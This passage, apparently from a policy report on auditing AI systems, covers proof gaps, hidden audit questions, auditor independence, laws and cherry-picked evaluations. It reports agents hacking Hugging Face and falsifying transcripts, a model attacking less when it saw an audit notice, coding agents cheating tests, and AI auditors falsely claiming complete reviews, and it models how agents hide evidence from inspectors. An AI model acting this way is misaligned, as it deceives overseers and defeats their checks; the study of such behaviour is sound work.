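Gong and colleagues found a different gap. The cryptography is sound here too, but a proof shows only that the output is correct for the declared architecture and the committed weights, not how much computation the operator did. An operator with secret weights can declare a large model and choose weights that make it equivalent to a much smaller one. The operator can then run the small model, charge for the large one, and still produce valid proofs.

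They call for protections that tie a correct answer to a verifiable amount of work. They also suggest testing the model's behaviour, comparing the model with a reference model and monitoring the service, but did not test how well these measures would work. The problem doesn't arise with public weights, since anyone can compute the commitment from the published files. It also matters less to an auditor who tests what the committed model does, because the tests measure the model that customers get. It would matter a great deal for a rule or a price based on a model's size.

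### Hiding the questions from the operator

An operator that can recognise an auditor's questions can answer them differently from other users' questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the results.

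An operator may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit it would otherwise fail. Suppose an auditor puts 400 cases to a model, 200 from each of two groups of people, to see whether it approves one group more often. If the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the limit, the operator can pass by changing two answers (0.01 × 200). To catch this, the auditor can plant questions whose true answers it already knows, for example from using the public service as a customer. With 20 planted questions that the operator can't recognise, the chance of catching it if it changes two answers is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%. If the operator had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%.

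Godinot and colleagues make cheating harder by hiding from the operator which answers count. The operator has to answer a much larger set of candidate questions and send the auditor a digest that commits it to its answers. The auditor then fetches the answers it wants by private information retrieval, which lets the operator search its list using an encrypted request without learning which entries it returned. Godinot and colleagues prove that hiding the same unfairness then takes many more false answers, and they report that the method adds little computation. The operator doesn't have to change its model or produce a proof of each answer.

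The auditor could test the purchasing agent in a similar way, by supplying several thousand invented invoices, asking which need an exception, and counting only a few hundred of the answers. However, an operator could have a more careful model answer the whole set. Hiding which answers count would not prevent this, so the auditor would depend on the planted questions or on proofs that the committed model gave the answers.

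### Tools that act outside the proof

A purchasing agent does most of its important work through other systems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (the stated program really produced this output from this input) from data integrity (the input came from the stated source). The paper notes that data can be wrong even when a program can show that it fetched the data from a given website.

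A proof of the chair decision would pass, because the committed model really did read the supplier's note and release the money. This would be useful evidence: the operator couldn't later blame a different model or claim that someone had edited the reply. But the proof would leave several questions open:

- whether the warehouse receipt in the prompt was genuine
- whether the harness carried out the call as the model wrote it
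- whether the agent made other payments for which nobody produced a proof

The last question is Zhao's problem again, because the operator decides which model calls to prove. The operator may also run a different model in production, as with an attested audit. To guard against this, Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest attested hardware, signed logs of which model was loaded, or a hash chain of every input and output.

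The usual statement also makes the input public, so anyone checking the chair decision has to see the prompt, which includes the supplier's prices. An auditor could instead prove that the orders, receipts and invoices were matched correctly. The matching program, commitments to the month's records and the number of violations would be public, but the records would stay secret. If the bank and the delivery company signed hashes of their own records, the program could also check that the secret records agree with them. A reviewer would then learn that March had seven violations without seeing any prices or trusting the operator's copy of the payments. Nobody has published timings for such an audit, but comparing quantities on 2,000 invoices takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. The reviewer would still need to know that the company had no other bank account.

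## The case for independent auditors with legal powers

An examiner with legal power over banks can ask them whether a company has other accounts, but no cryptographic proof can show that it has only one. Supporters of independent auditors base their case on legal powers of this kind. They argue that findings usually disappear because the audited company appoints the auditor, pays the bill and can block publication, and they want to take those decisions away from the company.

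An auditor who wants to keep the client can drop the chair finding before committing it anywhere, without breaking a hash or forging a signature. Sealed logs, attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs don't remove that motive.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that the motive matters comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

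The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- The plant got an auditor chosen at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured again (a back-check).
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings agreed with the back-checks.

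Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine dust and soot. In the back-checks, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at once were more truthful about the plants that didn't pay them. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

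The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

As in the old Gujarat arrangement, the company being audited usually pays the auditor of an AI system. But a chimney is easier to audit than an agent, because a second team can measure it again. A second auditor of the agent's run on 12 March would have only the records. Because the operator's log may be incomplete, a back-check on the purchasing agent would have to start from the bank's statement. Tests of a model are easier to repeat, provided the operator has kept the same version.

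Any accounting firm can compare invoices with receipts, so a regulator could randomly assign firms to audit purchasing agents. But very few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and choosing randomly among three or four auditors would do little to stop a company from getting to know them.

Even occasional back-checks can deter a dishonest auditor. Suppose a second team repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, and always finds what the first team left out. An auditor that drops one finding in each of ten audits has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being caught.

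### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. It covers developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than about a year behind the most capable. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. The proposal grades audits by how much deception they could withstand, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

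| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, access to one system and some documents | Obvious gaps between policy and practice | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
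| AAL-3 | Years, any system, process or decision | Most concealment | Collusion, or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might be ready by late 2027 with heavy investment.

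A reviewer who trusts neither the operator nor the auditor needs something close to AAL-4. An AAL-3 audit depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent, and according to the proposal, a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 also depends on the technical methods, because it requires tamper-evident logs and attested hardware as well as inspectors.

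Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, since a sound finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company might offer its well-behaved purchasing agent for audit while another department runs an agent with wider permissions and no spending limit. To find the second agent, auditors need access to systems the company didn't offer. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking random samples of logs, accounting for the company's use of computing power, and paying bounties to whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

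#### Who pays

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client, sell consulting alongside audits, or accept payment that depends on the result. People who move between AI companies and audit firms should wait out a cooling-off period, and standard contracts should make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor.

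These rules are sensible, but the proposal requires another source of money only from AAL-3 upwards. At the two lower levels, the audited company can still choose and pay the auditor, so for now the recommended audits could keep the arrangement that produced the 7% figure in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body could repeat an audit with the same access, as a back-check, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

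Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure against AI risks, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work well, and their employers would gain customers if audits became normal.

#### What the public sees

The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections. Everyone else would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair.

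Audits can be more secretive in practice. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the institute where Brundage works. After both sides had approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model were loaded into an enclave that Google ran. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The arrangement protected both parties' secrets well, but outsiders learned only how the audit worked and not how Gemini performed.

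### Auditors on the company's own staff

Many large companies have an internal audit department that examines other departments and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should have one too. Internal auditors can have access to nearly everything all year, with less risk of leaking secrets than an outside firm. They can check whether monitoring works in daily operation and whether managers follow the company's rules for releasing a model. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assessments of AI companies cover such matters.

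A company can staff its audit department itself, hire a firm to do the work, or appoint its own chief auditor and bring in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because the chief auditor can decide who sees the most sensitive material. They accept that in-house and mixed teams raise more doubts about independence than a hired firm does.

In the case of the chair payment, an internal auditor might well find the violation first, because she could compare the agent's log with the payment system at any time. But she would report it to the operator's board, and customers would hear of it only if the operator told them. Brundage and colleagues therefore judge that internal audit is not independent enough on its own to give outsiders credible assurance. Its reports would still help an outside auditor with a right to read them decide where to look.

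### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The outside investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident shows how far an independent team can get without legal powers. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

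OpenAI supplied the investigators' evidence, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board. This let the investigators study in detail what the agents did and what reasons they gave. For example, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, by making one command look like another.

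They had less control over what was missing. They told OpenAI in a private report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. They couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped early on 12 July. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

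OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no remit to check it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

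The terms of publication favoured OpenAI. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in their private report. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that were not disclosed in the text, and they stated that it had not.

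METR took no fee, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. Central payment, as in Gujarat, would therefore have changed little. But METR depends on AI companies for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and readers have no particular reason to doubt them, but readers can't tell which sentences were softened.

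Only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would remove this pressure. METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and proposed compulsory investigations after severe incidents, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

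### Why more inspections can mean better hiding

Auditors with legal access still have to decide how often to use it. Gans and Holden (2026) study this question with an economic model in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* A provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect. The agent can stay within its permissions or break them, and if it breaks them, it can put effort into hiding the evidence. According to Market Business News, Gans and Holden find that more inspection stops some agents from breaking the rules and gives the rest a stronger reason to hide what they did.

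Both effects can happen at once, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an agent loses 100 points if a violation is exposed. If it leaves the evidence alone, any audit will expose the violation. If it hides the evidence, it loses 4 points, but an audit then has only a 20% chance of exposing the violation. If p is the chance of an audit, the agent loses an average of 100p points by leaving the evidence alone and 4 + 20p points by hiding it.

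| | Audit chance 4% | Audit chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost if the agent leaves the evidence | 4 | 10 |
| Average cost if the agent hides it | 4.8 | 6 |
| Cheaper choice for a violator | Leave it | Hide it |
| Gain above which violating pays | 4 | 6 |
| Share of violations exposed | 4% | 2% |

The extra audits deter every agent that would have gained between 4 and 6 points. All the others now hide the evidence, so auditors expose half the share of violations they did before, even though they carry out two and a half times as many audits. An operator that looked only at the number of exposed violations would overestimate how much its agents had improved.

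#### When rare audits are enough

Market Business News summarises three conditions under which even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model. Some evidence must survive the attempt to hide it, the agent must not know before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty.

In the invented example, an agent that hides a violation loses 24 points on average if the audit chance is 10% and the penalty is 1,000 (4 for hiding, plus 10% × 20% × 1,000). It loses the same amount on average if the audit chance is 1% and the penalty is 10,000. But if the agent could destroy all the evidence for 5 points, it would gain from any violation worth more than 5, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits. This is an economic reason to keep a second record, such as a bank statement, that the agent can't reach.

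The second condition can fail in practice. *Blindfold* (2026) tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, with planted instructions to carry out an attack unless it saw an audit notice. Across 560 test cases, the model carried out the attack 22.1% of the time without the notice and 14.6% of the time with it. An auditor who saw only the audited runs would have underestimated the attack rate by about a third. The model needed to be told to look for the notice; when the instructions didn't mention it, the effect was not statistically reliable.

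Fines also don't deter software agents, so the penalty has to be part of the objective an agent learns in training. Gans and Holden consider an impossible task that earns credit only if completed. If the worst penalty for cheating is losing that credit, cheating can look better than stopping. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tasks like this by accident. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit to an agent that recognises that the task is impossible and stops.

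Their result is a theorem about agents that weigh benefits against drawbacks, and real models may behave differently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding models the chance to pass tests by cheating. A warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models in the planned comparison, while a sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. Operators should try the sentence first because adding it takes almost no effort, but a rule in the prompt gives an outsider no evidence that the agent obeyed it.

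*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical study of the July incident, argues that agents that watch others break the rules for days without consequences will come to expect none. Inspectors must therefore occasionally catch an agent where the others can see it. Putting the records out of the agents' reach works whatever the agents believe about inspection.

The same reasoning applies to companies. An operator that expects an inspection can stop misbehaving, or it can discuss the misconduct by phone to avoid leaving a written record. A regulator that doubles its inspections without also obtaining records from banks and suppliers may make operators more careful about what they put in their files without much improving their conduct.

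### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify a hash chain, an outside copy or a second writer, so an operator could comply with logs that only it can check.

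These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that pays for office chairs falls into neither category. Even for the listed uses, most companies may assess their own compliance without an outside body.

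Developers of the most capable models can choose to sign a separate EU code of practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its largest risks properly, but can choose an internal or outside auditor for the role. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. A signatory can skip this if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, so the shortage of auditors also affects what signatories are obliged to do.

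Two voluntary standards add some detail. ISO/IEC 24970 describes which events an AI system should log and in what form, and European standards bodies have worked on adopting it to support Article 12. AIUC-1, from the AI Underwriting Company, is written for AI agents and covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. To be certified, a company must let third parties test its agent. The AI Underwriting Company also insures agents, so it could lose money if the tests are too easy.

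In the United States, California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The law penalises false statements and protects whistleblowers, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it used no evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

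According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals from members of Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the view in this section because it would station government evaluators inside AI companies.

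All the American measures concern developers of powerful models, so a furniture buyer's customers can't use them to find out whether the buyer's purchasing agent followed the matching policy in March.

### Leaving it to buyers

Customers, insurers and investors can demand audits without waiting for a law, but so far few seem to have done so. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* cites an MIT index in which 23 of 30 leading agents had no third-party testing.

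The argument for relying on them is that they can move quickly and ask for what they need. A customer of the furniture buyer could require in its contract that an auditor compare the agent's log with the bank statement every quarter. It could also choose and pay the auditor itself, which would solve the main problem in Gujarat without a regulator. Private standards can change within months, while a law that fixed today's test methods would soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues add that direct mandates could burden developers without making anyone safer. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health and defence.

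But a small customer can't impose such terms and often has to accept whatever report the operator publishes. Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Hugging Face was attacked by agents it had not paid to use. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release, so no buyer could have demanded an audit.

Competition among auditors can make matters worse, as AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl criticizes a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom under which the government would license private verifiers, and developers that opted in would get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government certification. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages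 of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank went to another. Punishment can also be trivial. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000.

Scholl's objection holds for verifiers that the developer picks. It is much weaker against auditors whom a regulator assigns at random, because a company that disliked its auditor could not switch to another.

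### Making it compulsory

A law can require audits of companies that would never volunteer for one. It can give auditors a right to documents, make it an offence to lie to them, and protect them from being sued over an honest report. It can also let an auditor get records directly from a bank, a mail provider or a model company. A private contract can provide some of this, but only if the operator agrees.

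The power to compel audits is useful only with a competent regulator, and extra detection can overwhelm one. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to find violations while the firm uses AI to redesign its way around the rules. Partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog of cases instead of deterrence. If people must review every case the AI flags, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection. A regulator that received logs from thousands of AI purchasing agents would face this problem immediately.

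Government control could also compromise auditors, because a government may want to protect a national champion or punish a company for political reasons. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments have a say in appointing the oversight body's board, and that many board members come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

The case for giving auditors legal powers is strongest for frontier developers, whose failures can hurt people who never bought anything from them. For a purchasing agent, a narrower law might be enough. It could require the records to be kept for several years, let the customer's auditor obtain the bank's copy, and penalize hiding an account. Such a law would be easy to enforce because banks already keep the records. It would not help an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, because bank records don't show that.

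## Can a dropped finding be detected?

An auditor with a legal right to every document can still see the chair payment, leave it out, and publish a report with six violations instead of seven. A reviewer can detect the omission only if a record outside the auditor's control shows that there was a seventh. The kind of record needed depends on what was left out.

| What is missing | In the March audit | What would expose it |
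|---|---|---|
| A test the auditor planned and didn't run | Nobody compared the payments with the goods receipts | A plan fixed before the audit |
| A test the auditor ran and didn't report | The auditor drew ten samples of invoices and reported the cleanest | A count of runs that someone else keeps |
| A finding the auditor made and removed | The chair payment | A register of findings that the auditor can't edit |
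| A limit on coverage that the report leaves out | Two departments never sent their records | A full list of the records, compared with a log of what the auditor read |

All four are omissions from the auditor's work. Actions missing from the agent's log are a separate problem, which calls for a second party, such as the bank, to record them too.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a model handles 80% of invoices correctly, and each run of a test uses 400 new invoices. The score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of two percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02). A single run scores 80% on average, while the best of ten independent runs averages about 1.54 standard deviations higher, or 83%. If the pass mark were 83%, a single run would pass about 7% of the time. Publishing only the best of ten would raise that to about half the time, and the published run would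 still be genuine.

Runs that share questions tend to have correlated scores, which reduces the gain. If the correlation is r, the average gain from ten runs is 1.54 × √(1 − r) standard deviations, or about 1.1 when r is 0.5. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 correlated variants of a model need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

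An outsider usually doesn't know the correlation or the number of tries, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries would make a published lead statistically unconvincing. On one leaderboard, 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing even assuming no hidden tries.

Researchers can selectively publish whole studies in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

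### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known real case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. A company could publish the score of the variant it liked best and withhold the rest.

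To measure how much this helped, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits from the noise. How much it benefits is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as more votes arrived. Both sides have a stake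 in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

The site has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

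Fresh votes remove most of the inflation because they are cast after the company has made its choice, so they don't include the chance results that influenced it. Luck and colleagues proposed choosing the questions after the operator has committed to a model. This works for the same reason, even if nobody knows how many versions the operator tried.

However, companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw the losing ones, and only they see those results. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and strictly limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The April 2026 policy does neither. This may not matter much for a ranking of released models, but if 26 of 27 versions had failed a safety audit, the reviewer would want to know why the last one passed.

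### How much disclosure exposes a cherry-picked model

An operator may also choose between models on grounds that don't affect the score. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who want a model to give a particular answer in a particular case, for example in a lawsuit. In what the paper calls soft manipulation, the developer trains many models of about equal accuracy and keeps one that gives the answer it wants. In hard manipulation, the developer edits the numbers inside a finished model.

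Their analysis assumes that developers will describe their methods vaguely but won't tell outright lies, for fear of penalties.

| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the chance to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a plan registered beforehand | Caught | Caught |

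An auditor who has the code and data can discover the original model and see that someone edited it. This check doesn't detect whether someone selected one model and rejected others, because the selected model does come from the disclosed code and data and the auditor never sees the rejected models.

To find out how often selection works, Chou and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets. By switching to a model whose error was within 1% of the reference model's, they could reverse the decision for 48.5% of people in a dataset of German credit applicants, 38.4% in one of Florida defendants, 12.8% in one of home-loan applicants and 4.6% in one of census records. Extra checks on accuracy and fairness cut the first two figures to 35.0% and 22.9%. These were small prediction models, but an operator could search through an agent's instructions and settings in much the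 same way.

None of the 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards covered by one review requires developers to register a plan in advance. Registration also works only if it comes before the search, because an operator that already has the data can search in private and then register a plan that leads to the model it has picked. To prevent this, someone else has to hold back the test data until the plan is registered.

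### AI auditors that leave files unread

Auditors increasingly have AI agents do the reading, and the agents often skip material without saying so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. The agents were asked to report how they had scoped the review. The files all fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

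Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents therefore gave a misleading account of what they had covered in more than half of all runs. When agents had to delegate part of the work to other agents, coverage improved. But they didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

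The researchers designed the jobs so that a thorough review would be demanding, and simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour. It may therefore be less common in shorter audits. A program measured the coverage, but an AI judge decided which reports were misleading.

Of the four omissions, this is the easiest to detect, because a program can compare the list of files with the log of the agent's tool calls. In Rowstron's design, a hash chain already covers everything the AI auditor reads. A reviewer should ask for a coverage list computed from such a log and ignore the agent's summary. Ghanem and Al-Bander would not let a report that doesn't declare its scope support any conclusion beyond what the auditor observed. The operator may supply an incomplete list of files, so the auditor should check it against another source, such as the departments named in the company's accounts.

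### Registering the plan

A useful audit plan lists the policy version, the tests, the sample, the number of runs and the rule for stopping. If the plan contains ten tests and the report has nine results, the reviewer can ask about the missing one. Drug regulators already require this kind of plan to be registered for clinical trials.

Auditors sometimes have good reasons to skip a test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand research that AI has done for them. Under this proposal, auditors can decide not to hold an audit, but they must then issue a screening report with their evidence and reasons. The same rule would suit any planned test that an auditor drops.

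If the operator mustn't see the tests beforehand, the auditor can publish a hash of the plan instead of the plan itself. But as with timestamped reports, the auditor could log hashes of a strict plan and a lenient one and choose later which to reveal, so the log should accept only one plan per audit and treat anything later as an amendment.

A study may make many amendments to its plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports on a preregistered study that logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result, and halted and redid four defective launches. This is a good record, but a reviewer would have to find the few amendments that affected the conclusions. In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to document and justify each departure from the plan. It would also help to log which results the evaluator had seen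 before each change, because a change made after a bad result deserves more suspicion.

Few people in AI commit to an evaluation plan in advance. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues don't require preregistration, and researchers in other fields find that it adds stress and makes projects longer, though they still recommend it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 635 AI benchmarks and found no links to preregistrations, though their software may have missed some. The funding appeal *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, written by the developer of a tool for sealing such plans, also describes adoption of checkable commitments as close to zero.

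### Counting the runs

Readers can't tell from a plan whether an auditor ran a test ten times and reported only one run. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should publish about tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities, including the number of runs, the exact version of the model, the results that would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer registered those criteria in advance. Carro and colleagues note that the reports major developers publish with their models don't show whether the developers ran other tests and left them out.

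Evaluators can have a legitimate reason to leave details out of a report. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency but accepts that evaluators should withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that details were withheld and who has seen them.

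These standards still depend on the developer to report the right number. A stronger method requires an entry in an outside log before each run starts and another when it ends, so an abandoned run leaves a start entry without a result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a log for testing whether AI research agents have really discovered something.

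Every attempt in Ning and colleagues' protocol also uses up part of a fixed error budget, so a developer who starts again has less of it left. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% risk of passing a result that should fail, and allots 1% to each attempt. After five attempts the budget is gone, even if the developer abandoned three of them halfway. Ning and colleagues ran their trials locally, without the independent authority that the full protocol requires.

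Someone can still practise without registering a run. The best protection is to keep the test questions secret until the log has issued a receipt for the start of the run. In an attested audit, for instance, the enclave could decrypt the questions only after it receives this receipt. This wouldn't stop an operator from practising on similar questions of its own.

### Registering each finding

The most direct protection for the chair finding is an immediate record that the auditor cannot change or delete. Each time the auditor identifies a violation, it sends a hash of the finding to a log run by another organisation and gets back a numbered receipt. At the end of the audit the log contains seven entries, so if the report lists only six violations, the reviewer can ask the auditor to reveal the missing one. If the auditor refuses, the reviewer can reject the report as incomplete.

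A register also protects an honest auditor from pressure. A client that knows the seventh entry will stay in the log has less reason to ask the auditor to drop it.

Auditors need a way to correct mistakes. If a second delivery note turns up showing that the other 20 chairs had arrived on 11 March, the auditor should leave the original entry in the register and add a new entry that withdraws it and gives the evidence.

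A finding is easiest to drop between the time an auditor notices a violation and the time it is registered. A human auditor can phone the client first. A matching program leaves less opportunity for this because it can send each mismatch to the register before anyone sees it. But an auditor who already has the records could run the program privately and then choose a sample that leaves out the chairs, so the plan has to specify the sample before the auditor receives the records.

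### Several auditors and the right to dissent

Two auditors who examine the same records separately can expose each other's omissions. They should register their findings before comparing notes, or one may copy the other. If three auditors each independently had a 20% chance of dropping a particular finding, the chance that all three would drop it would be 0.8%.

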